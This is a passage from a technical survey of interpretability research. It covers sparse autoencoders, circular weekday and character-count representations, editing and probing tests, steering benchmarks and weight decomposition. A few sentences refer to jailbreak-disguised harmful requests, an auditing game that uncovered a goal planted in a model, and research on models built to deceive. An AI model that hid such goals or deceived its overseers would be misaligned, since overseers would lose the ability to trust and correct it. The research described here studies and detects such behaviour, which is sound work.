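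The argument uses no information about later layers, so the result is the same whether every later circuit reads animals, every later circuit reads attributes, or the model is the drawing network. Bushnaq's objection to sparse autoencoders therefore also applies to the theorem. The theorem identifies the most efficient sparse description of a set of vectors, and that description need not consist of the variables the network computes with.

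A defender of the theory could fairly reply that a thousand fixed vectors are unrealistically uniform, since real text also includes tiny elephants and furry ones. If the model represents a tiny elephant as "elephant" plus "tiny", richer data would make "tiny" an atom alongside the animals. But the dictionary's values would still differ from those used by a circuit that reads size, because the circuit also responds to an ordinary mouse, for which the "tiny" atom would not activate.

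More variety does not help with the drawing network either. If all fifty attributes vary freely and each always has some value, the vectors fill the fifty dimensions, and many other sets of fifty directions describe them just as well. The theory is about sparse dictionaries with more directions than dimensions, so it does not apply here. It also does not cover nostalgebraist's language model, in which drawing is one task among many and its fifty variables are absent from most text. Those variables are always active together, but the recovery principle requires any two features to sometimes occur separately. Peng and colleagues note that no method could separate two features that always occur together.

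The theory is strongest for features that come and go independently, like the subjects of a text. For these, it gives good reason to expect that separate latents will replace composed ones as dictionaries improve, and the tests support this to a considerable degree. The theory is much weaker for variables that always have a value, which are the ones Bushnaq expected a network to use when it generalises well.

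Lim and colleagues' findings about which latents recur are also in tension with the theory. They had expected isolated directions to be the most reliable, because every run should be forced to find them, but latents with many close neighbours in the dictionary recurred more often. These were real matches, since matched latents were active on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90. Peng and colleagues regard clusters of neighbouring directions as a sign of molecules that share an atom, and in their dictionaries the overlap between related spelling latents nearly vanished at the largest size. If they are right about clusters, some of the most reproducible latents in small dictionaries are mixtures. This is only a possibility, because the two studies used very different models and dictionary sizes, but it is a reason not to rank latents by how often they recur.

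The choice of embedding models limits the tests in a more basic way, because an embedding is the model's final output and feeds no further layers. Search systems usually compare whole embeddings, by angle or dot product, rather than reading single directions. The persistent latents may be excellent units for describing what an embedding contains, but these models have no later computation that could use them as variables. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the predictions next on the residual stream, which later layers do read.

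## Curved and multi-dimensional representations in trained networks

In the theory of atomic features, as in ordinary autoencoders, a feature's value is one number along one direction. Some of the best-studied representations in language models don't fit this description. The standard example is the days of the week, whose activation vectors lie roughly on a circle in calendar order.

### Days on a circle

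Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found this circle using sparse autoencoders. They grouped the latents for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B into clusters with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and looked at the shapes the points formed. In one GPT-2 cluster, the seven days of the week formed a ring. The months and the years of the twentieth century formed rings in two others.

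A representation that takes two coordinates, such as a ring, could still be two separate features, as latitude and longitude may be for a place on a map. Engels and colleagues therefore call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible only if no rotation of the axes splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Real data meet this standard only to a degree. When the researchers scored 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by it, the three rings ranked between 9th and 28th. The standard is purely statistical, so it can't show what later layers do with a ring.

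To test whether models use the circle, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", which Mistral 7B completed correctly in 31 of 49 cases and Llama 3 8B in 29. At the token for the day, they moved the activation vector to another day's point on the circle and set the rest of the vector to its average. In early layers, this pushed the answer towards the new day almost as strongly as copying in the entire vector from a prompt about that day. Later layers therefore read the day from these two dimensions. However, finding a circle is little evidence that a model uses it, since GPT-2 has one too and got only 8 of the 49 prompts right, about as many as guessing would.

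### Seven days, two descriptions

Suppose the days sit on a circle at equal steps of about 51.4 degrees, starting with Monday at (1, 0). Friday is then at (−0.90, −0.43). One can describe each day by its two coordinates, x and y, or by seven latents, each pointing at a different day, with exactly one active at a time. Both descriptions reconstruct all seven vectors perfectly.

Adding three days means turning by 154.3 degrees:

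x′ = −0.90x − 0.43y

y′ = 0.43x − 0.90y

For Friday, x′ is 0.81 + 0.19 = 1 and y′ is −0.39 + 0.39 = 0, which is Monday. The same four weights work for every day. With seven latents, adding three days requires a list of seven links (Monday to Thursday, Tuesday to Friday and so on), and adding four days requires another list.

The latents are more useful for describing how a model recalls a fact about Friday, such as that many offices dress casually then. A neuron can also pick out Friday from the coordinates, as ReLU(−0.90x − 0.43y − 0.7), but it is hard to tell from this formula that the neuron detects Friday. The weighted sum −0.90x − 0.43y is 1 for Friday and 0.62 for Thursday and Saturday, so only Friday exceeds the threshold of 0.7.

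| Computation | Two coordinates | Seven latents |
|---|---|---|
| Add three days | One rotation for all days | Seven links |
| Recall a fact about Friday | A weighted sum and a threshold | One link |

A sparse autoencoder learns the seven day latents regardless of which computation the network performs. Its latents can't be negative, so it would need four to represent x and y, one for each direction along each axis. Those four give an average L1 of 1.27 and an average L0 of 1.86, while the day latents give 1 for both. This is the "red triangle" calculation again, except that x and y have no separate meanings a person could name.

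### What "linear" means

Chris Olah answered Engels and colleagues in July 2024, in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He conceded that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had run two claims together: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considered the mathematical claim much more important, and split it into two conditions. When several features are present, their vectors add up, and when a feature is more intense, its vector gets longer without changing direction. A circular feature can meet both:

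h = s (cos θ, sin θ) + other features

The angle θ determines the day, and s determines its intensity. Each day is then a ray from the origin, and a probe for Friday works as it would for a one-dimensional feature. The rings that Engels and colleagues found are consistent with this, since the points varied most in intensity and their overall shape was more like a cone than a circle.

Olah thought that most interpretability work could adapt to multi-dimensional features with little change, but would have to start again if features did not combine by addition. His definition makes the linear representation hypothesis compatible with the weekday circle, because it still requires features to add but no longer requires each one to be a single number. This weaker hypothesis allows features to have any number of dimensions, so it no longer determines where one feature ends and the next begins. Bushnaq's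 thousand animals could also satisfy it, because one can treat their fifty-dimensional space as a single feature with one term in the sum. That removes the double counting, but one still has to explain the circuits that read "elephant" and "size" inside that space.

Olah also asked what makes a shape one feature rather than a collection of one-dimensional ones, and suggested looking for continuity. If "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for a single feature. Engels and colleagues had run a similar test on Mistral 7B. "Very early on Monday" moved Monday's point towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, so the circle seemed to meet the continuity test.

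### A curve that counts characters

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) provide a more detailed case in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not a picture of the page, so it has to calculate how many characters the current line contains, compare this with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits.

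Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activation vectors for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95 per cent of their variance took six dimensions. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, even though the averages do not lie along a single direction. Ten latents from a dictionary of ten million cover the curve. Each responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters, and two or three are active at a time.

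Interventions confirmed that the model uses the curve. In a prompt whose line was 42 characters long, Gurnee and colleagues swapped in the average vectors for other character counts. Changing only the six dimensions altered whether the model predicted a line break. Removing these dimensions noticeably worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

They also found how the model reads the curve. An attention head multiplies two vectors by weight matrices and compares the results with a dot product. Before this step, the vectors for character count and line width overlap by at most about 0.25. The matrices of certain heads rotate one curve against the other so that, for many different widths, the overlap is almost 1 when the count is slightly below the width. A single number for each quantity would not work, because the dot product would be count times width, which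 keeps growing with the count and has no peak near the end of the line.

Gurnee and colleagues consider the latents and the curve valid descriptions of the same thing. They found the mechanism through the latents, but this left them with many small pieces and links, which they call a "complexity tax". The curve is the better unit here by Chughtai and Bushnaq's standard of the simplest diagram, but it is harder to find because researchers must know the variable before they can plot a curve for it.

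### How autoencoders cover a curve

Michaud and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, up to several dozen. If each latent covers one arc by itself, the largest squared error is 0.15 with eight latents and 0.02 with 24. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, the subdividing stopped early. Olah's condition on intensity requires this variation, so real circular features may be an easier case than a circle of fixed radius.

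Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved a general version of the problem. Let a feature have d dimensions and let the autoencoder use at most k latents for it at once, with k smaller than d. To keep the error below ε, the number of directions must grow at least in proportion to

(1/ε)^((d − k)/k).

With one latent, halving the error takes about twice as many directions for a circle and about 32 times as many for a six-dimensional feature. The theorem assumes that the feature's values vary in all d dimensions around some point. A thin curve in six dimensions doesn't meet this assumption, so it can need far fewer latents, as the character count does.

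In real models, autoencoders break curves up. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three outcomes. An autoencoder captures a curve if the same few latents are active everywhere on it and together span its space. It shatters the curve if different latents cover different stretches. Dilution is the intermediate case, in which many overlapping latents are active but no small group is enough to capture the curve. On synthetic data with 48 known shapes, capture was best when about four latents were active at a time, and worse with fewer or more.

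They then trained five autoencoder designs on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and examined shapes for days, years, colours, temperatures and other concepts. The autoencoders needed many more latents to reconstruct a shape well than the shape has dimensions, so they were in the diluted state. Someone inspecting the latents one by one would have had little chance of noticing the shape.

### Groups and subspaces as units

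One remedy is to keep the autoencoder and group its latents afterwards. Engels and colleagues grouped latents that have similar directions. The weekday example shows a weakness of this method. Neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, but Monday and Friday have one of −0.90, so the cluster is connected only through neighbouring days. Bhalla and colleagues instead used which latents are active together and which exclude each other, adjusting for how often each latent is active. On three known shapes with three latents each, this clearly separated the groups, while similarity of direction did not. The method also found a shape nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues still regard it as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

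Dalili and Mahdavi designed an autoencoder, SASA, that uses groups of directions in place of single directions. Its sparsity rule limits how many groups are active, but an active group can use all of its directions freely. For GPT-2 small, they trained a SASA with 4,096 groups of six directions and 20 groups active per token, and compared it with ordinary autoencoders that used the same number of directions.

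| Measure | SASA | Best ordinary design |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the member of a family, such as which weekday | 86% | 69% |
| Absorption in such families (lower is better) | 24% | 46% |
| Preserved quality of the model's predictions | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Auto-interpretability score | 83% | 88% |

In Mistral 7B, one group contained all twelve months in a ring. An ordinary autoencoder had spread this ring over at least a dozen latents. Removing the group's subspace from the activations reduced the probability of a month's name, where one was expected, from 86 to 41 per cent.

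SASA therefore recovers structure that ordinary autoencoders tend to break up, though its reconstruction is modestly worse. It can also merge several features when a group has more dimensions than it needs. One group in GPT-2, for example, responds to days, months, years and seasons, which the model may well treat as separate variables. On synthetic data, groups that matched a one-dimensional feature still used about four dimensions, even with a penalty meant to remove the unnecessary ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat such designs as a change in the candidate unit, whose value depends on whether it captures the distinction under study.

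Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, use latents that add up squared projections. On the weekday circle, x² + y² equals 1 for every day, so one such latent can detect weekdays in general, and the position in its plane gives the day. Across autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty, individual latents agreed by 15 to 50 per cent, but the space they jointly described agreed by more than 90 per cent. Similarly, Gerasimov and colleagues' autoencoders found the same synthetic plane but different directions within it. The higher figure is for all latents together, so it doesn't show that the runs agree on where one shape ends and another begins. Dooms and colleagues have not yet tested their latents with interventions.

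### Whether the network uses the whole circle

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds days and months as ordinary numbers, even though the weekday circle seems well suited to addition by rotation. Asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February in later layers. The addition happens in layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. At that token, probes found no reliable circle of months or days until layers 22 to 25.

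To confirm this, Feucht and colleagues copied part of the activation vector from one prompt into another. Copying from "6+8=" made the model answer a question about months with February. Copying in the opposite direction made it answer an addition problem with 14, or sometimes 114, and never with a month. In layer 18, 28 neurons perform most of this computation for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. Without them, accuracy on addition fell from 95 to 24 per cent.

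These neurons compute on circles for numbers, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Bhalla and colleagues saw the curve of years split into fragments, with many latents responding to the last digit and active every tenth year. Because this model also calculates with last digits, some of those fragments may be closer to its variables than the smooth curve is.

Engels and colleagues studied slightly different models, but their interventions are compatible with all this. They changed the day's vector at the day's own token, before the model did any arithmetic. A model that converts Friday to a number still has to read the day from some representation, so moving the vector to another day's position changes the sum just as it would change a rotation.

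Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the points between the days on the ring have any meaning in Llama-3.1-8B. In an early layer, they moved the vector for a day around the ring at constant speed. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between, so the ring seemed to function as seven separate states. Near the end of the network, the same movement changed the output smoothly. Earlier work had taken this smoothness as evidence of a continuous representation, but so close to the output, a mixture of two vectors may simply produce a mixture of two words.

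They also repeated the test with times of day. Clock times shifted the vectors around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving a vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted train time by at most about a minute, while an equally large step in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours. Given these results, the weekday circle looks more like seven features than one by Olah's midnight test.

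Sentences that expressed uncertainty about the day didn't produce vectors in the gaps either. For sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the vectors moved inwards along the ray for one day, not across to the other. This fits Olah's idea that a vector's length represents intensity. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are discrete, and that the words for the days in the model's output account for part of the step pattern. A concept that varies continuously, such as colour, might behave differently.

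Moving a vector from Friday's point to Monday's changes the model's answer whether the model has one circular variable or seven separate ones that happen to form a ring. Distinguishing the two requires testing points between the days or examining the weights that read the shape. The character-count curve has the best evidence of this kind, because one pair of matrices aligns count and width along the whole curve. But a long enough list of links between count latents and width latents would describe the same matrices.

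## Interventions and practical tasks

A latent may be useful even if it isn't one of the network's own variables. Researchers usually defend a latent by showing that changing it changes the output in a way that fits its label. They have also compared dictionaries with simpler methods on practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests.

### What a successful edit shows

The most direct way to edit a latent is to encode an activation vector h, change one entry of the code z, and put the decoded result back into the network. This also discards whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so the effect of the edit gets mixed up with the effect of the reconstruction error. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a version that keeps the error:

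h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here z′ is the edited code and D is the matrix of dictionary directions. Switching on one latent at strength α adds α times its direction to h.

If the animal-drawing network is about to draw an elephant and a researcher switches the "elephant" latent off and the "giraffe" latent on, all fifty attributes change to a giraffe's values and the network draws a giraffe. The same would happen if the network had a real giraffe variable, so the edit shows that the latent influences the output but not that the network uses it as a unit.

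Setting both latents to half strength would be more informative. If the later layers read attributes, the network should draw a single animal with a medium-length neck, which nobody would predict by treating the latents as a list of animals. The test of points between the weekdays had the same purpose.

Editing is a weak test of a direction, because a successful edit rules out only directions that the network ignores entirely. In the network that approximates x² with three neurons, only the direction (1, 2, 2) matters. Yet a push along the latent for "three" changes the output by 80 per cent as much as an equal push along (1, 2, 2), because the two directions overlap. This weakness may also explain why autoencoders with nearly random directions matched trained ones at causal editing.

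An edit can even change a model's answer through a route that the model never normally uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues recount a counterexample of this kind by Makelov and colleagues, which can be illustrated with two numbers. Let x be 1 for texts about Paris and −1 for texts about Rome, and suppose no later layer uses it. Later layers do use a second number, y, but y is 0 on every ordinary input. A researcher who suspects that the direction (1, 1) encodes the city edits a Rome text's vector, (−1, 0), so that its component along that direction matches a Paris text's. This adds (1, 1), giving (0, 1). Now y is 1, and the answer changes to Paris. But the model must normally tell the cities apart in some other way, since x has no effect on later layers and y never varies on ordinary inputs.

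A failed edit is also ambiguous, because if a network computes something in two places, removing a variable it uses may have no effect. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore count a targeted edit with the predicted effect as moderate evidence for a mechanism. They consider the evidence stronger if the study also controls for reconstruction error and tests other routes through the network.

### Cases, classes and variables

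One interpretability researcher who made the giraffe objection in early 2024 later defended units like "giraffe". On this view, possible units range from single memorised cases, through classes of similar inputs, to the basic variables of the computation. All of them can be useful if people say which they mean.

In one example, a model learns to name four kinds of object: a "blegg" is a blue egg, a "blube" a blue cube, a "regg" a red egg and a "rube" a red cube. One layer represents colour and shape, and the next combines them to choose a word. If researchers examine the model on twenty pictures, they can describe the earlier layer with two variables, with four classes of object, or with a list of twenty cases.

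Other properties, such as a furry or slightly translucent surface, also affect the choice of word a little. They can push the vectors for the four kinds of object out of a single plane, so two directions no longer reconstruct them well. An autoencoder may then learn four latents, one for each kind, and with a large enough dictionary it may learn one for each picture.

Software engineers use classes of this sort to test programs. They can't test every input, so they divide the inputs into groups that the program should treat alike and test a few from each, a method called equivalence partitioning. If the model's internals differ clearly between the four kinds of object but hardly at all within each kind, someone checking whether small changes to a picture can fool the model has four cases to study instead of one for every possible picture. For facts a model has memorised, such as celebrities'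 birthdays, even single cases can be the right units. Outside toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, the same researcher knew of no features that were definitely basic variables, so anyone who accepts only basic variables as features would have very little to work with in a language model.

This is a good defence if someone has checked that the network treats the members of a class alike. An autoencoder groups inputs because their vectors are similar, but the network may still treat those inputs differently. For example, a shop's program might be meant to charge for delivery only on orders below £50. Tests at £20 and £80 would both pass, but they would miss a stray rule for orders of exactly £60.

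The defence also includes the concession that an account in terms of classes will probably predict the network wrongly on new kinds of input. For example, someone who knows that the model uses colour and shape can at least predict that it will choose either "blegg" or "regg" for a purple egg, while the list of four kinds doesn't include purple eggs.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a real latent with this weakness in Gemma-2-9B, one that responded to the phrase "living room". They scored it by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). The latent scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on similar French ones, because it wasn't active on the French phrase at all. They tried translations into 15 languages, and none activated it as strongly as the English did. Someone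 who tested it only in English could have mistaken it for the model's general concept of a living room.

### Probing for known properties

The living-room sentences were one of 113 yes-or-no tasks on which Kantamneni and colleagues compared autoencoders with ordinary methods. In others, a classifier decided whether a headline came from a front page or whether a name belonged to a basketball player. The ordinary classifiers used the model's activation vector at the last token. The autoencoder-based classifier used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples.

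Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding an autoencoder to a practitioner's existing methods improves results, assuming the practitioner tries each method on held-out data and keeps the best one. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would choose the autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would fall slightly. They had expected autoencoders to help when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, because a classifier using a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn the wrong pattern than one using thousands of raw numbers. On average, autoencoders didn't help in any of these conditions. On eight tasks whose test examples differed in kind from the training examples, they often did worse than logistic regression.

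A weak baseline can make autoencoders seem more useful than they are. Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for autoencoders when probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation at the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks, and the autoencoder's share of wins rose from about 2 to 20 per cent. But the baselines still used only the last token. When they could also learn which tokens to attend to, the autoencoder's share fell to 9 per cent. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the results as substantially more negative than those the same researchers had posted a few months before.

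The latents did reveal problems in the data. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, but it often did not match the labels in CoLA, a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Many of the disputed sentences turned out to be ungrammatical, and a majority vote of three language models differed from a quarter of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On the mislabelled sentences, this latent was right more often than logistic regression. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, a latent for punctuation led the researchers to notice that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. In both cases, however, they found that they could have discovered the problem by looking at what an ordinary classifier responded to.

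### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure on a safety-relevant task. Lewis Smith had criticised the strong feature hypothesis the year before. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are additions meant to make a model comply. They also turned some harmful-looking requests into harmless ones, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained.

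The team trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with different jailbreaks and different harmless additions, such as an instruction to repeat the text in capitals. If latents approximate the features the model uses, a probe that reads only a few latents should rely on the relevant features rather than accidental patterns. The team therefore expected autoencoder-based probes to do well on this test set, even if ordinary probes did better on examples like the training data.

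An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of examples. No single autoencoder latent could separate even the training examples well. About 20 latents together could, and they also did well on new examples of the familiar kind, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar kind. Further training of the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap.

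The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each vector, which removes the limit on the number of latents. This probe, too, was significantly worse on unfamiliar requests than a probe on the original vectors, so the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information, regardless of how the latents are divided up.

As in the probing study, the latents helped find faults in the data. The team used them to discover that harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and then removed these differences. This may have helped the linear probe, which could otherwise have relied on formatting.

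### Whether a failed task counts against the latents

Smith and colleagues gave two possible reasons for the result. Harmful intent may not be a basic concept for the model, in which case the autoencoder could be working properly while the linear probe mixes many concepts. Or it may be a basic concept that the autoencoder is bad at learning.

A commenter on their report developed the first possibility, proposing that the model may use its own notion of harmfulness, "schmarmful intent", which agrees with the benchmark 98 per cent of the time. A latent that captured this notion exactly would score lower on the benchmark than a probe trained on its labels, even though it would describe the model more accurately. The commenter suggested that predicting the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, would be a fairer test. This test would suit the giraffe dispute much better, because a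 variable the model uses should help to predict its behaviour on unfamiliar requests.

Marks objected more broadly that even if autoencoders split activations into understandable parts with nothing missing, classifiers that use only a few of those parts might not generalise much better. Kantamneni and colleagues also allow that a basis of the model's true representations might offer only a mild advantage. Neel Nanda, a senior member of the DeepMind team, replied in the same exchange that a slightly worse score would not have troubled him, but that such a large gap suggested the autoencoders had not found the right concepts.

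Marks is right that poor probing results are weak evidence about whether latents are variables of the model, but the linear probe's success is equally weak evidence that its direction is such a variable. The information lost in the reconstruction is stronger evidence against the latents being a complete list of the model's features, because a complete list should preserve that information.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) cite the DeepMind result as one of several disappointments that they think count against the whole attempt to understand networks from small parts upwards. Another is saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of an input matter most to a model's decision but barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict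 by tracking individual molecules. A short explanation of an enormous model, they argue, must leave out the unusual cases where safety problems often arise. They recommend starting from patterns across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering.

The DeepMind result adds little to this argument. A direction found by a linear probe is also a pattern across many neurons, and the probe's success doesn't show that smaller units are useless for explaining what a model does. The results on steering also show that methods that start from such patterns don't always do better.

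### Steering with a latent

Steering means changing a model's activations so that its answers take on some property, such as mentioning baseball. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compares methods for steering and for detecting concepts on two Gemma 2 models. Its 500 concepts come from published descriptions of latents, and a language model wrote example texts with and without each concept. For steering, another language model gave each answer three separate scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and an answer with a 0 on any of them gets 0.

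| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a few added weights | not tested | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both jobs | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference between average vectors with and without the concept | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Latent chosen by its published description | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |
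| LAT, a representation-engineering method | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |

The linear probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts and among the worst at steering. A direction that detects a property is not necessarily good for steering toward it, as Garg and colleagues' example of "cat" and "happy" also showed, so neither task can replace the other as a test of a latent. LAT, which looks for one direction across many neurons, as Hendrycks and Hiscott advise, was barely better than the described latents at detection and slightly worse at steering.

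Wu and colleagues partly attribute the poor performance of autoencoders to the published descriptions of latents, which were written by a language model and often missed abstract meanings. If a description is wrong, the test uses the wrong latent, while the other methods learn the stated concept from examples. In the table, choosing latents with labelled examples closed most of the gap in detection, which supports this explanation, but made no useful difference to steering.

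Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, obtained much better steering by choosing and labelling latents differently. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with terms such as "baseball". They looked for latents that were active on posts with a given tag and mostly inactive on others, removed those that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs. In Gemma-2-9B, the tags from several sites gave scores about equal to the LoRA score in *AxBench*, but still below the score for prompting.

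The comparison with LoRA favors the latents, because the LoRA figure comes from the original 500 concepts, while the new figures come from tags selected for having a latent that fits them well. Prompting also scored higher on these tags, so they may be easier. Still, Jørgensen and Hansen's method chose latents that steered better than random ones even with their old descriptions, and leaving out the filter for effects on the output made only a modest difference. Latents that reliably indicate a topic therefore often influence it too, but a "giraffe" latent in the drawing network would pass the same test.

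All these methods require strong interventions on the model's activations. In *AxBench*, stronger steering always made models worse at following instructions, and Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents "controlled damage". Such strong interventions may move activation vectors far outside their usual range, which makes it harder to infer how the model works without steering.

Results are also mixed on tasks with other goals. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a comparison of methods for making a model answer in a chosen language. Differences between average vectors scored 84.5 and latents scored 42.3, but the two methods used different layers, so the choice of directions may not explain the whole gap. Suppressing latents to make models forget dangerous knowledge has also had mixed results.

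### Discovering concepts and acting on them

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng and colleagues argue that these failures all occur in tasks where someone names a concept in advance and then tries to act on it, as in detection, steering and unlearning. They argue that autoencoders do better at discovering concepts that no one has named in advance.

One of their examples is a study by Movva and colleagues of which headlines attract readers. The researchers trained an autoencoder on embeddings of the headlines, selected the latents that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. These descriptions served as hypotheses, for example that headlines about a certain subject get more clicks. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting, topic models or counts of short phrases did, and human raters found its hypotheses more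 helpful.

Another example is Anthropic's research on how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". Units for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the second line. This suggested that the model was planning ahead, and interventions supported that interpretation.

Peng and colleagues explain the difference as follows. A latent that misses some examples is a bad detector, and a reconstruction contains less information than the original vector. But such a latent can still help researchers form a hypothesis about headlines, which they can then test by labeling the headlines themselves, without using the latent.

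This also makes the giraffe critique irrelevant to some uses. If pictures of giraffes get more clicks, "giraffe" is a good discovery whether or not any network computes with it. The rhyming couplet is different because the claim there is about the model's own computation. A "rabbit" latent is a good lead, but finding it doesn't settle whether later layers read it as a unit. Peng and colleagues list both examples under discovery, although the second needs much more evidence.

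The proposal accounts for most but not all of the pattern. Smith and colleagues mention a study in which latents were better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text. They also mention signs of success in making image generators forget concepts. In both cases the concept was known in advance. Peng and colleagues accept such exceptions and claim only that autoencoders have a particular advantage in discovery.

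Autoencoders are not always the best tool for discovery either. Marks and his colleagues organised an auditing game in which investigators had to find a goal planted in a language model, and autoencoders helped them find it. However, Marks later wrote that semantic search, which looks for texts by meaning, was a good baseline. He concluded that people can learn more from training data without looking inside the model than he had realised. Ordinary classifiers would also have revealed the bad grammar labels and the telltale full stops.

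Marks also described a use that fits neither side of the distinction. A classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies may rely on their gender. The concept of gender was known, but his team had no labelled data that separated it from profession, which the usual supervised methods would have needed. They instead removed latents that seemed to concern gender. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too, which made the result less impressive. Marks still thought that most of interpretability's value lay in such cases. For example, it may be very hard to collect data that separate "say what I think is right" from "say what the human thinks is right". Another participant doubted that such cases would arise often if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

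The results therefore seem to depend more on whether labelled examples are available than on whether anyone knows the concept. Supervised methods do better when someone can supply good examples, and *AxBench* shows that a language model can now easily write them for almost any concept with a name. That leaves two uses for autoencoders, which are finding concepts nobody has thought of and handling concepts that no available data can isolate. The evidence for the first use is much better.

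### How laboratories use these tools

After its negative results, the DeepMind team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority but kept using them to explore data and investigate puzzling behaviour. It turned to comparing versions of a model and studying models that were built to deceive or that reason at length. In December 2025, a group led by Nanda argued that the field should move away from complete reverse engineering towards smaller goals with practical value. One member of the team now compares autoencoders to methods for clustering data, which can suggest hypotheses without revealing the "true" directions a model uses.

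Anthropic has continued to build large dictionaries, increasingly with transcoders and related designs that model computations across layers. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, used latents to find the mechanism behind line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then described it more simply with a curve.

Lamsiyah and colleagues, who reviewed 138 studies in 2026, give similar practical advice. Someone who wants to detect a known property should start with a well-tuned supervised probe, and someone who wants to control a model should try simple directions in activation space before training a dictionary. They see a stronger case for an autoencoder when researchers want to explore many questions with the same set of latents.

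## Decomposing the weights instead of the activations

Bushnaq's answer to the giraffe problem was to split a network's weights into separate mechanisms before looking for the directions those mechanisms read. This approach is called parameter decomposition, and he and his colleagues have developed three versions of it since January 2025, first at Apollo Research and then at Goodfire. They have applied the latest version to a small but complete language model.

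### Parts that read one direction and write another

A weight matrix W turns an activation vector h into another vector, Wh. One can write any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part is a matrix of rank one, which means that it reads a single direction, v, and writes a single direction, u:

Wh = u₁(v₁·h) + u₂(v₂·h) + u₃(v₃·h) + …

There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this, and the number of parts can exceed the number of rows or columns. Parameter decomposition chooses among them with three demands:

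1. The parts add up to the original weights.
2. On any one input, the network needs as few of the parts as possible.
3. On that input, one can remove the remaining parts, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the network's output.

The approach could return both kinds of direction in the thousand-animals model because the first requirement is only that the parts add up to the weights. A dictionary with both kinds would count the activation vector twice. In a weight decomposition, one part can read "elephant" for a circuit that looks up facts while another reads "size" for a different circuit, and each gets its full value from the same vector h.

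### Why removal in any combination matters

The weekday circle shows what the third demand adds. Suppose a layer adds three days by rotating the circle. Two parts are enough to do this. One reads the x coordinate and writes (−0.90, 0.43) scaled by x, and the other reads the y coordinate and writes (−0.43, −0.90) scaled by y. Nearly every day needs both parts.

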